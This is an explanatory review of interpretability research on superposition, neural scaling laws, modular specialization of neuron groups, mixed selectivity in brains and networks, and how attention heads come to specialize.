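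Michaud and colleagues tested this by training networks with 10 to 500 hidden neurons on 500 sub-tasks, some of which came up much more often than others. Each sub-task was to determine whether three particular bits contained an even or odd number of ones. Wider networks solved more sub-tasks, roughly from most to least frequent, and each sub-task went from unsolved to solved at a fairly definite width.

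The choice of sub-tasks probably explains much of the difference between the two results. A few neurons can approximate *x*² crudely, and each further neuron improves the approximation by less, so it is better to give every sub-task some neurons. A rough answer to an even-or-odd question is useless, so finishing one sub-task before starting the next works better there. The same contrast between diminishing and increasing returns determines whether features share a dimension.

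A growing network can also use added neurons for new things first and to duplicate existing neurons later. Song and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers to compute √((*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*x*₃ − *x*₄)²). As the network grew, the error at first fell faster than 1/*N*, possibly because the added neurons did new things. Later, the added neurons mostly duplicated existing ones, and the error fell in proportion to 1/*N*.

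It isn't clear which pattern dominates in language models. Michaud and colleagues tracked individual predictions across Pythia, a set of open models of different sizes trained on the same text. Some predictions improved abruptly at one size, but most improved at several sizes. That could mean most predictions draw on many separate skills, or that skills aren't all-or-nothing. Michaud and colleagues assume that they are, but say this is probably their riskiest assumption.

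### Weak and strong superposition

In both accounts, each sub-task has its own resources, which leaves out superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) focus on superposition in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, using the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with up to 10,240 features of unequal frequency and layers of 8 to 1,024 dimensions.

Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With weight decay, the layer kept directions for roughly as many features as it had dimensions, mostly the most frequent features, and dropped the rest. They call this weak superposition. They also tried negative weight decay, which pulls the length of every feature's direction toward 1. The layer then represented all the features with overlapping directions, which is strong superposition.

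Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features the network doesn't represent, as in the quantization model. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to 1/*i*^α, with α above 1, the loss should fall as 1/*m*^(α−1), where *m* is the number of dimensions. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. The squared components of a unit vector in *m* dimensions add up to 1, so its squared overlap with a random direction averages 1/*m*. The squared error from interference is proportional to the squared overlap, so the loss should also fall as 1/*m*. In the experiments, the loss fell with an exponent close to 1 whether the frequencies followed a power law, an exponential or a straight line.

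Frequencies that fall very steeply are an exception. Liu and colleagues estimate that only about *m*²/2 features can have overlaps this small, and the features beyond that number can dominate the loss. Their data fit an exponent of 1 or 2(α − 1), whichever is larger, though they did not derive this rule. The table shows what these formulas predict when the number of dimensions doubles.

| Frequency of the *i*-th feature | Fall in loss, weak superposition | Fall in loss, strong superposition |
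|---|---|---|
| 1/*i*^1.2 | 13% | 50% |
| 1/*i*^1.5 | 29% | 50% |
| 1/*i*² | 50% | 75% |

At the same width, networks with stronger superposition had lower loss. Widening a layer with strong superposition reduces interference between features without giving each feature its own dimension. The typical overlap between two feature directions falls from about 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions to about 0.016 in 4,000.

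### What Liu and colleagues measured in language models

To test whether real models resemble the strong case, Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They looked at the output head, the last matrix in the model, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. It scores a token by how far the final activations point along that token's row. The researchers treated each token as a feature and its row as that feature's direction.

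The average squared overlap between rows was roughly 1/*m*. Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1, and for that value the toy model predicts a loss proportional to 1/*m* under strong superposition. Liu and colleagues found that, apart from a part that doesn't depend on model size, the loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04.

This is weaker evidence than it may appear. The head needs a row for each of more than 50,000 tokens but has at most a few thousand dimensions, so the rows must overlap if every token has a direction. Random directions in *m* dimensions would also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*. More importantly, most interpretability researchers are interested less in tokens than in features such as "this text is in French", which Liu and colleagues did not measure in the layers before the head. Shi and colleagues conclude that the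 measurements support one interpretation of the head but don't identify what makes the loss fall in the network as a whole.

The larger models in these families also tend to be deeper, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of width. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that loss falls in proportion to 1/depth as well, probably because layers with similar functions average out one another's errors. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, therefore give width and depth separate terms:

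*L* = *c*ₘ/*m* + *c*ₗ/*ℓ* + (a term that shrinks with training time) + *L*₀

Here *ℓ* is the number of layers, and *L*₀ is the loss that remains because text is not fully predictable. With the best balance of width and depth, the sum of the two size terms is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −1/3.

Song and colleagues obtained the same exponent from a model without any superposition, so we can't use the Chinchilla measurements to decide which explanation is right. Liu and Gore acknowledge that the mainstream view, which Michaud and colleagues share, instead traces the power laws in loss to power laws in the data. A more direct test, in line with a suggestion by Shi and colleagues, would change only the width or the feature frequencies and check whether interference predicts the change in loss.

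### Computing a feature takes more room than storing it

Liu and colleagues' toy model only stores features and reads them back. A real layer also has to compute new features from old ones, such as "cup on the left" from "cup" and "on the left". *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a lower bound on the number of neurons this requires.

In the main example, each input feature is on or off, and at most two are on at once. A task is an ordered list of *d* pairs of features, and the network must output whether both features in each pair are on. The same architecture must be able to perform every such task, with only its parameters changing between tasks.

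The proof works by counting. The *d* outputs can appear in *d*! different orders, and each order is a different task that needs its own parameter settings. The parameters must therefore hold at least log₂(*d*!) bits, or roughly *d* log₂ *d*. For a million outputs, log₂(*d*!) is about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per parameter, the network needs about 2.3 million parameters, the number of connections between two layers of about 1,520 neurons each.

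With the number of layers and the bits per parameter fixed, this argument gives the √(*d* log *d*) bound mentioned earlier, so a layer with *m* neurons can compute at most about *m*²/log *m* features. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit, so in principle a million features can share far fewer than a million neurons.

Doubling the width of a layer roughly squares the number of sparse features it can store, but multiplies the number it can compute by only between two and four. A wider layer can therefore still compute more features per neuron.

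The bound applies when the inputs are sparse and on-off, the order of the outputs matters, and precision and depth are fixed. The architecture may make some errors, but it must be able to perform the whole family of tasks, so the bound doesn't limit a network that has only one task. For example, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) constructs networks that compute the answer for every pair of inputs. According to Shi and colleagues, the width needed grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of inputs, even when the inputs are in superposition. This width is below Adler and Shavit's bound because the list of pairs never changes, so the parameters don't have to specify it. A trained language model is also a single function, so we can't use the bound to determine how many features it computes.

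In the simplest version of this construction, each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs and fires when at least two of them are on. Averaging the outputs of all the neurons connected to both inputs in a pair gives the answer for that pair. Every neuron therefore contributes to many answers.

Training does not always find solutions like this. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. When training minimized the squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. When training minimized the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

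### Should scale alone give each feature its own neuron?

A growing network could give each feature its own neuron only if the number of neurons caught up with the number of features worth representing. That seems unlikely for language. Adler and Shavit cite researchers who found about twelve million interpretable features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and thought the full number was probably orders of magnitude higher. If growth mainly adds rarer skills, as in the quantization model, the number of features also increases as the network grows. If a layer is in strong superposition, growth makes the overlaps between features smaller but doesn't remove them.

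The most important features could still get neurons of their own. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* looked for neurons that recur in separately trained models, because a neuron dominated by one feature should reappear in another model, while one that mixes many features is likely to differ from model to model. It ran the same text through two models and matched two neurons if each was the other's closest counterpart by correlation.

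In language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of matched neurons grew as the total number of neurons to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. The total grew about fiftyfold over this range, from 40,000 to 2 million. At those exponents, the number of matched neurons would grow 7- to 15-fold, while their share of all neurons would shrink by a factor of 3 to 7. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

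In larger Pythia models, the matched neurons were also more selective, each affecting the scores of fewer output tokens. The other neurons stayed unselective. One matched neuron in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters almost perfectly picked out JavaScript from code in several languages.

The paper explains these results with a budget argument. It assumes that isolating a feature in a single neuron has diminishing returns, that the total budget for isolation grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and that the importance of features follows a power law. Under these assumptions, the number of well-isolated features grows more slowly than the network. But the argument also assumes that features outnumber neurons at every network size, so it can't explain why they would. The measurements are also indirect, because they check whether a neuron recurs in another model and affects few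 output tokens, which are only signs that it has one meaning.

A different test supports the same conclusion. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) examined 1,000 random neurons from language models of several sizes and found that a neuron's best-matching feature stood out less in larger models.

Scale alone, at least in dense networks, therefore probably produces more single-feature neurons, though they make up a smaller fraction of the whole. A random sample of neurons from a larger model should contain a smaller proportion that are interpretable, but a researcher who first selects the neurons that recur across models should find more of them, with clearer meanings.

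## When do separate groups of neurons take on separate jobs?

A group of neurons can have one job even if every neuron in it is polysemantic, so we can't learn much about how a network divides work between groups by counting single-feature neurons. Béna and Goodman studied how groups divide work in their two-digit networks, where they could fix the groups in advance and change the resources available to each.

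### Two groups and one bit

Each network has two groups of recurrent neurons, which exchange activations over two to five time steps before the network produces its output. In the basic version, each group receives an image of one handwritten digit. If both digits are even or both are odd, the correct output is the first digit. Otherwise it is the second, so for a 0 and a 3 the correct output is 3. The networks also learn the reverse rule, which keeps the two digits equally important.

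This task makes specialization easy because each group can recognize its own digit and pass on only whether that digit is odd or even, which takes a single bit.

With 25 neurons per group, there are 625 possible connections in each direction. Béna and Goodman's formula for structural modularity gives the following values of *Q* for different numbers of connections.

| Connections in each direction | Fraction *p* of those possible | *Q* |
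|---|---|---|
| 625 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 69 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.498 |

Specialization was still weak at *Q* = 0.4 and rose sharply only as *Q* approached its maximum. Near the maximum, small changes in *Q* correspond to large changes in the number of connections. In the table, going from 69 connections to 10 changes *Q* by only 0.08, and going from 10 to 1 changes it by less than 0.02.

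An earlier version of the experiment, in Béna and Goodman's *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), gave an even more extreme result. It used groups of 100 neurons, with 10,000 possible connections in each direction. Two of the three measures began to rise only above *Q* = 0.49, or fewer than about 100 connections each way. For the third measure, they searched for the 5% of the network's weights that worked best for naming one digit and checked which group these weights belonged to. This measure began to rise at a lower *Q*, but rose only slightly until *Q* was around 0.4.

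The groups shared more information than the one bit they needed because additional connections made the networks more accurate and training did not penalize a group for learning about the other group's digit.

### What each group can see, and what it can handle

Having few connections promotes specialization only if it keeps information from a group. When both groups received both images, specialization was much weaker and depended less on the number of connections than on whether a single group had enough neurons for both digits. A shortage of either connections or neurons can therefore produce specialization, but under different conditions.

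The groups also specialized more with a shared readout than with competing outputs, and more when their activity had to pass through a layer of only five neurons before the readout. Béna and Goodman suggest that this narrow layer limits how much of the task the readout can do itself.

Groups of neurons specialize less when their sub-tasks are similar. When Béna and Goodman made the two digits match more often, specialization fell, because recognizing one digit then helps predict the other. Specialization rose when they replaced the digits with letters and drew each group's letters from a different part of the alphabet. Each group then had less to gain from what the other had learned, and would have needed more neurons to handle both sets of letters.

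Specialization can also change while a network processes a single input. In networks with separate inputs, a shared readout and many connections, specialization dropped as soon as the groups began to communicate and then stayed level. When the images contained fresh noise at every time step, specialization kept falling, probably because each step gave the groups new information to share.

In another version, each digit emerged from noise at a random time. While only one digit was visible, both groups came to represent it, even the group that normally handled the other digit. Once both were visible, each group first represented its own digit, but this difference then faded. A probe applied only at the last step could therefore miss a division of labor that existed a few steps earlier.

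### When the data keep a group from specializing

A network can have groups of neurons suited to separate jobs and still not use them that way, because the training data favor other solutions. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues studied this in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024). They used linear networks, which have no activation function, so they could calculate the whole course of training exactly.

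Their inputs describe each object by its properties and also include one input that is on only for that object. In the simplest example, three properties with two values each (large or small, square or circle, red or blue) make eight possible objects. Likewise, some outputs depend on one property and others are unique to one object.

A group of neurons that learned only the link between properties and property outputs would generalize from few examples. It needs three objects whose lists of properties are linearly independent, since every other object's list is then a weighted sum of those three. Three objects chosen at random are independent in this sense 57% of the time, and four objects chosen at random include three that are 91% of the time. A network that also uses the unique inputs must be trained on all eight objects.

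Jarvis and colleagues proved that a single shared hidden layer never isolates the easy part, for any dataset in the family they studied. As the network learns to connect property inputs to property outputs, it also connects property inputs to unique outputs and unique inputs to property outputs. Giving the two kinds of output separate hidden neurons removes only some of these links. Full specialization requires separating the inputs as well, so that one group of neurons handles only the properties and the other handles only the unique parts.

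This condition is hard to meet. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a group of neurons that should detect the color red. If many red images contain a Ferrari logo, the group will learn to rely partly on the logo, because the logo also predicts the right answer.

They tested the idea in a nonlinear network on images of three handwritten digits in a row. The network had to identify each digit separately and also pick the whole number out of 1,000 options. When the two kinds of output shared all hidden layers, the error on the separate digits could not fall fully until the error on the whole number had fallen too. A second network gave each kind of output its own set of layers, with half as many filters (detectors applied across the whole image) in each set. Its separate-digit outputs were the only ones to reach nearly zero error on new images. Both sets of layers received the same image,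 so separating the outputs was enough here without separating the inputs, perhaps because no part of an image identifies the whole number on its own.

These networks had plenty of neurons but failed to specialize because they could fit the training examples without doing so. This hurt their performance only on new inputs.

### What expensive wiring does

So far the researchers divided the neurons into groups themselves. In a brain, groups might form on their own because long connections take up space and use energy.

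Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, placed 100 recurrent neurons on a grid in a three-dimensional box. They minimized

*L* = *L*ₜₐₛₖ + *γ* Σ |*W*ᵢⱼ *D*ᵢⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ|

where *W*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between neurons *i* and *j*, and *D*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them. *C*ᵢⱼ is their communicability, which measures how easily signals spread from one to the other along all possible routes. The number *γ* sets how much these costs count. In comparison networks, the penalty was just Σ |*W*ᵢⱼ|, so a long connection cost no more than a short one.

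One set of networks had to remember a location and later choose the closer of two options. Another set, whose neurons send brief pulses as biological neurons do, had to recognize spoken digits. In both, *Q* increased during training even with the simple penalty, but it increased more when the penalty also included distance and communicability. The strong connections were also concentrated on fewer pairs of neurons. Longer connections tended to be weaker, with a modest correlation of −0.28 by the end of training.

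Distance alone may not be enough to produce modular wiring. Béna and Goodman point out that in two earlier studies of wiring costs, including the one that introduced this type of network, modular wiring appeared only with an additional penalty or optimization technique.

According to Sheeran and colleagues, spatially embedded networks also develop mixed selectivity, where individual neurons respond to several task variables at once. A penalty on wiring can therefore group neurons into clusters without giving each neuron a single job.

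### Groups that form inside one population

Béna and Goodman acknowledge that other researchers found specialized function even in networks without modular wiring.

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained to recognize both faces and objects developed separate systems for the two, although nothing in the design favored this division. Other visual categories also separated, to varying degrees.

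Lesions provide more direct evidence of what such neurons do. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* examined a network that learned to tell images apart without category labels. Silencing the neurons that preferred faces mainly affected recognition of the categories that activated those neurons most, with a correlation of −0.61 between activation and the effect of the lesion. The correlation was still −0.54 when only the most face-selective 1% of neurons in each layer were silenced. Silencing face neurons in the first five layers also strongly reduced the response to faces in the sixth, so face neurons in different layers are functionally connected. However, the deficits were graded, and correlations of this size leave much of the variation unexplained.

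Faces and objects are different inputs, but many cognitive tasks use the same inputs and share some steps. Neuroscientists trained a recurrent network with 256 neurons on 20 tasks of the kind they give to laboratory animals, such as remembering a direction, comparing two stimuli or responding in the direction opposite to a cue. They measured how much each neuron's activity varied within each task. The neurons fell into roughly a dozen groups, which corresponded to processes that several tasks shared rather than to single tasks. Switching off one group mainly impaired the tasks that required an opposite response, and another group was active both in simple decisions and in comparisons that relied on memory.

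Whether such groups formed depended mostly on the activation function. The researchers trained 256 networks with different settings. More than 80% of those with a ReLU or a smooth version of it had over five groups, while about 80% of those with functions that level off at high values had two, the smallest number the method could report. Penalties on weights and activity made less difference, and the researchers could not explain why the activation function mattered so much.

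A network can also separate tasks without giving them different neurons. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* analyzed 20 networks that had each learned five choice tasks. Four of the tasks activated the network along largely the same directions. The fifth, which required memory because it presented the options one after another, used directions nearly perpendicular to the rest. As with the rotated "cup" and "left" features, the same neurons can carry both signals without interference, so an experimenter who looked only for separate neurons would miss the division.

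Brains also reuse directions across tasks. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) recorded neurons in monkeys that switched between three related tasks. The same sets of directions represented the relevant information in several tasks, but each task engaged them differently.

### Why the prefrontal cortex mixes

The prefrontal cortex, a brain region important for planning and decisions, contains many neurons with mixed selectivity. The leading explanation, from Rigotti and colleagues (2013), is that neurons that mix variables nonlinearly let a simple readout compute complicated combinations of those variables (as described in Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024, *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*).

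Suppose a readout should be 1 if exactly one of two conditions, A and B, holds. No weighted sum of a neuron for A and a neuron for B can do this. If either condition alone raises the sum by 1, both together raise it by 2. Adding a mixed neuron that fires only when both conditions hold solves the problem, because

A + B − 2 × (A and B)

is 1 when exactly one condition holds and 0 otherwise. The mixing is then useful for the computation, and would be useful even with plenty of neurons.

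It isn't clear how much of the prefrontal cortex works this way. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) cites other recordings in which different prefrontal neurons represented different variables. It suggests that mixing may be common in animals that have practiced a few trial types for a long time. Such an animal can treat each trial as one of a few familiar cases and doesn't need to combine variables in new ways.

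The order of training may matter too. In the experiments with 20 tasks, networks that practiced all the tasks together formed distinct groups of neurons. When networks learned tasks one after another, with a technique that protected earlier learning, their neurons had mixed roles, in a way that resembled recordings from the prefrontal cortex.

### When separate neurons use less energy

Biological neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. Whittington and colleagues proved that under these constraints, the linear code that uses the least energy represents statistically independent variables in separate neurons. Dorrell and colleagues then derived an exact condition for this separation that also covers variables that are not independent. The theory assumes more neurons than variables, so the scarce resource is energy rather than neurons.

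Take two variables, *s*₁ and *s*₂, that are uncorrelated, have an average of 0 and range from −1 to 1. A neuron whose activation is simply *s*₁ would sometimes be negative, so it needs a constant:

*z*₁ = *s*₁ + 1, *z*₂ = *s*₂ + 1

A neuron's energy is its average squared activation. Because *s*₁ averages 0, this equals the variance of *s*₁ plus the square of the constant.

The mixed alternative rotates the code by 45°:

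*z*₁ = (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 + *b*, *z*₂ = (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/√2 + *b*

The rotation changes only the constants, not the total variance or the total size of the readout weights, and *b* has to be just large enough to keep both neurons from going below zero. The penalty for mixing therefore depends on how low the combinations *s*₁ + *s*₂ and *s*₁ − *s*₂ can get. The table compares two sets of inputs, each with four equally likely pairs of values.

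| Possible values of (*s*₁, *s*₂) | Constant, separate | Constant, mixed | Total energy, separate | Total energy, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 1 | 0.71 | 3 | 2 |

In the first row, both variables can reach their lowest values together, so a mixed neuron needs a large constant, which raises its activity on every input. In the second row, one variable is always 0 when the other is at an extreme, so their combinations never get very low and mixing requires less activity.

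The points in the first row are the corners of a square. If we cut all four corners off a filled square equally, so that neither combination falls below −*t*, the squared constants of the two mixed neurons add up to *t*², while those of the separate neurons add up to 2. Mixing therefore gives a smaller total when *t* is below √2, or about 1.41, so cutting off only the tips of the corners is not enough to favor mixing.

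Dorrell and colleagues' exact condition depends on the shape formed by plotting every pair of values that occurs and stretching a rubber band around the points. For uncorrelated variables with the range used here, separate neurons are optimal if the band encloses a circle of radius 1. The square encloses this circle, but the diamond formed by the points in the second row does not. For correlated variables or other ranges, an ellipse calculated from the data replaces the circle.

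If all the corners are present, separate neurons remain optimal even when the variables are strongly correlated. Two variables could agree on 99% of inputs, as long as each of the four extreme combinations sometimes occurs. In the toy model of superposition, by contrast, the loss from sharing neurons depends on how often features appear together. The energy theory differs because it requires the network to reconstruct every input exactly, so one rare input can determine the constant. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the best code ignored very rare combinations.

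### Testing the energy theory

Dorrell and colleagues trained nonlinear networks on a version of the "what" and "where" task. Each image had one bright pixel, and the network had to report which region it was in and its position within that region. When region and position varied independently, hidden neurons specialized in one or the other if the network had a ReLU and penalties on activity and weights, but not without these constraints. Removing extreme combinations of region and position from the training data produced neurons that responded to both. Removing combinations along the diagonal did not, and correlating the two variables while keeping the extreme combinations had a smaller effect.

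The theory also offers an explanation for two experiments on grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at locations that form a regular lattice. In the first experiment, rewards rotated the lattice, but the cells still represented only location. In the second, the lattice warped toward the rewards. The first experiment included periods with randomly placed rewards, so every combination of position and reward could occur, though some were more common than others. In the second, the possible reward sites stayed fixed for a whole day, which ruled out some combinations.

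Dorrell and colleagues simulated this difference in linear recurrent networks by varying the share of rooms with fixed reward sites. Separate neurons encoded location and reward unless every room had fixed sites, in which case individual neurons encoded both. This closely matches the theory, but the simulation builds in the same energy costs that the theory assumes.

The proofs have an important limit. They apply only if each activation is a linear function of the variables plus a constant. A corrected version of Whittington and colleagues' paper gives a counterexample with two variables spread evenly between −1 and 1. It uses four neurons:

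ReLU(*u*), ReLU(−*u*), ReLU(*v*), ReLU(−*v*)

where *u* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 and *v* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/√2. One neuron handles the positive values of a combination and another handles the negative ones, so no constant is necessary. All four neurons mix the variables, yet the code uses half the energy of the best linear code with the same total readout weight.

The same trick also works without mixing, since replacing *u* and *v* with *s*₁ and *s*₂ gives separate neurons with exactly the same energy. Minimizing energy therefore does not select either arrangement in this example, and the evidence for separate neurons in nonlinear networks comes from experiments.

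Those experiments are fairly encouraging. When Whittington and colleagues gave deep ReLU networks a linear mixture of independent variables, every layer separated them. With a nonlinear mixture, only the later layers did. But non-negative activations are not always enough to produce separation. In the networks trained on 20 tasks, a non-negative activation function was among those that usually produced only two groups, and penalties on activity mattered relatively little, which the energy theory does not explain.

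### From small networks to language models

Some conditions in the energy theory have counterparts in ordinary machine learning. Many networks use ReLUs, and weight decay keeps weights small. Whittington and colleagues note that penalties on activity are less common. In their shallow networks, removing any one of the constraints led to mixed neurons. The residual stream of a transformer can also take negative values, so it doesn't need the constants that make mixing use more energy.

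A bigger difference is that the energy theory assumes enough neurons for every variable, whereas language models probably represent far more features than they have neurons. Even if saving energy favored separate neurons, a shortage of neurons would push models toward sharing them, and we can't tell from these experiments which effect would be stronger.

Findings about penalties on wiring length apply even less well to dense feed-forward layers. Any penalty on a connection there is the same however far apart the two neurons are, so distance doesn't lead training to form clusters. A general penalty on weights might still produce clusters, since *Q* also rose in Sheeran and colleagues' comparison networks.

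A neuron that represents one feature can appear to represent several if the analysis leaves that feature out. Dorrell and colleagues simulated an animal that tracks three objects whose positions are correlated but can occur in any combination. Each neuron represented one object, but when the analysis included only two of the objects, neurons for the third appeared to respond to both. Language models have many correlated features, and nobody has a complete list of them, so some neurons that look polysemantic may have a single meaning that researchers did not test for.

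Large models do have boundaries between groups of neurons, because designers build them from attention heads and experts. Heads in the same layer all read from the same residual stream, much like the groups in Béna and Goodman's networks with shared inputs, where specialization is harder.

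## Do attention heads specialize, and does scarcity make them?

At each token position, an attention head computes a short list of numbers called a query. It compares the query with a similar list, called a key, from every position it can read. If *q* is the query, *k*ᵢ is the key at position *i* and *d* is their length, the head gives position *i* a weight proportional to

exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*)

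and scales the weights so that they add up to 1, an operation called softmax. It then copies a weighted average of the information at those positions.

An attention head has only one attention pattern per position. If processing a verb requires information from both its subject and its object, a single head can only return a blend of the two, while two heads can retrieve them separately.

Each head is also limited in how much it can copy. Designers usually divide the layer's width equally among the heads to keep the number of parameters constant (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019, *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*). With 512 dimensions and 8 heads, each head can copy at most 64 dimensions. At the same total width, doubling the number of heads provides twice as many attention patterns but halves the number of dimensions each head can copy. "Scarcity" in an attention layer can therefore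 mean too few heads or too few dimensions per head.

### Heads in translation models

Much of the early evidence comes from translation models. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied transformers that translate from English. They focused on the encoder, the half of the model that processes the source sentence. It had six layers with eight heads each.

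They found three types of head with recognizable roles. Positional heads gave their largest weight to a neighboring token at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads followed grammatical relations. In an English–Russian model, the best head for linking verbs to their objects gave the object its largest weight 78% of the time. Always picking the object's most common position relative to the verb would have been right 41% of the time. The third type was a single head in the first layer that pointed to the rarest words in the sentence.

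To find out how many heads the encoder needed, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by an adjustable gate, then continued training the encoder with a penalty on the number of open gates. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. The full models scored about 30. On a standard English–Russian dataset, 10 of the 48 encoder heads were enough to stay within 0.15 points of the full model, and on film and television subtitles, 4 were enough to stay within 0.25 points.

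Pruning removed the specialized heads last. When 17 heads remained, they still covered every role the researchers had identified. When fewer remained, the shortage led some positional heads to track grammatical relations as well.

Michel and colleagues removed heads from a larger translation model without any further training. Removing each of the 96 encoder heads on its own changed the BLEU score significantly in only 8 cases, and in half of those the score improved. Most layers still worked with a single head. The main exception was the last of the layers that connect the decoder, which writes the translation, to the encoded source sentence. Reducing that layer to one head lowered the BLEU score by more than 13 points.

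Across the whole model, however, they could remove only about 20% of the heads, or 40% in the language model BERT, before performance noticeably suffered. Removing heads one at a time makes each look more dispensable than it is, because other heads can take over its work. Voita and colleagues were probably able to remove a larger share because they let the remaining heads adapt and pruned only the encoder, whose heads were the easiest to remove.

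### Why specialize if most heads are removable?

If an encoder can lose most of its heads after training, the finished model wasn't short of heads. Yet some of them specialized anyway.

A model may need more heads during training than afterward. Voita and colleagues pruned a model from 144 heads, counting all types, to 26, and its BLEU score fell from 29.6 to 28.9. A model trained with the same 26 heads from the start reached 28.4. They concluded that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model starts with few of them. This suggests that spare heads help specialization, although a half-point difference in translation quality is indirect evidence about what the heads do.

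Another explanation is that dimensions are scarce rather than heads. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) analyzes a task in which each of *m* items has to attend to exactly one other item. No item needs two attention patterns, so any benefit from additional heads must come from something else. The items share *d* dimensions, fewer than *m*, so they are in superposition.

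The interference within a head grows with the number of items it handles. In Adler's construction, a single head that handles all *m* items in *d* dimensions needs keys whose length is proportional to (*m*/*d*)² log *m*. If *m*/*d* heads handle *d* items each, the combined length of their keys only needs to be proportional to (*m*/*d*) log *m*. For 512 items in 32 dimensions, dividing the items among heads reduces the total key length by a factor of about 16, ignoring constants.

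Adler also trained layers with 1 to 64 heads on this task. For *m* items in *d* dimensions, the layers needed the smallest combined key length when they had roughly 1.65*m*/*d* − 6.6 heads, or about 20 heads for 512 items in 32 dimensions. Several heads also did better than one in a full transformer layer that used GPT-2's token representations.

A shortage of dimensions could therefore make it useful to divide work between heads even when one attention pattern would be enough. Adler suggests that models with many removable heads have more combined key length than they need, and that duplicate heads may help by reducing noise. But the experiments measured whether the layer found the right items, which it could do without dividing them among its heads as the construction does.

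### How heads become different during training

Michel and colleagues followed a small translation model through training. After the first two passes through the data, all its heads were about equally important. After ten passes, the model kept 85–90% of its BLEU score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, tracked individual heads in a small language model with two layers of eight heads each and no feed-forward layers. To estimate how much information it takes to specify a head's weights, they randomly nudged those weights, with the rest of the model fixed, and recorded the average rise in loss. The researchers trust the ranking of heads more than the absolute values, which may be inaccurate.

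The heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged. By the end of training, heads with similar curves tended to have similar roles. The researchers had identified these roles separately, by ablating each head and examining the tokens whose predictions worsened most.

| Type of head | First layer | Second layer | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | 0 | Attends to the token just before |
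| Current-token | 1 | 0 | Attends to the current token |
| Induction | 0 | 2 | Continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text |
| Multigram | 5 | 6 | Helps predict common token sequences, some with gaps |

Three of the multigram heads mainly matched brackets, quotation marks or paired expressions such as "neither … nor".

The model first learned which tokens tend to follow which others, and then longer sequences. Previous-token heads formed next, followed by induction heads. This order makes sense because induction heads depend on previous-token heads. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier, a previous-token head marks "Potter" as the token that followed "Harry". When "Harry" appears again, an induction head can find that mark and predict "Potter".

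Heads also changed roles during training. After 8,500 training steps, a first-layer head helped predict "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By step 50,000, a second-layer head had taken over this role. Another first-layer head initially handled common word fragments but ended up supporting the bracket-matching head in the second layer. A head's role partway through training may therefore be a poor predictor of its final role.

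Wang and colleagues describe a leading hypothesis that structure in the data drives specialization. Consistent with this, one of the two induction heads became more important for computer code than the other. But they compared heads within a single architecture, so we can't tell from their results whether fewer heads would have changed the outcome.

In a mathematical model, attention heads can become different without any scarcity. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyzes a layer that has to pick out one token from a sequence of noise. That token contains a signal made from a few hidden directions. All heads first move together toward the average signal. Small random differences then grow, and the heads split along one hidden direction after another, starting with the one that varies most.

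However, heads that split up can still do several jobs each. With the standard softmax, each head learned a mixture of the hidden directions. Its weights add up to 1 on every input, so it always contributes something, even when no token is a good match. When the researchers scaled the weights of all heads together, a poorly matching head could contribute almost nothing, and heads tended to learn one direction each. On handwritten digits, too, ten standard heads each mixed several digits, while ten modified heads learned clearly distinct ones.

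### Heads with several jobs, and jobs with several heads

Many heads in trained language models also perform several tasks. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features in the attention layer outputs of GPT-2 small, and looked at the ten features most strongly linked to each head. For about 90% of heads, these features were not all closely related, which suggests that each of these heads performs at least two tasks. One head both copied digits and helped to predict strings of random-looking characters at the end of web addresses. Ablation confirmed both roles without relying on the autoencoder.

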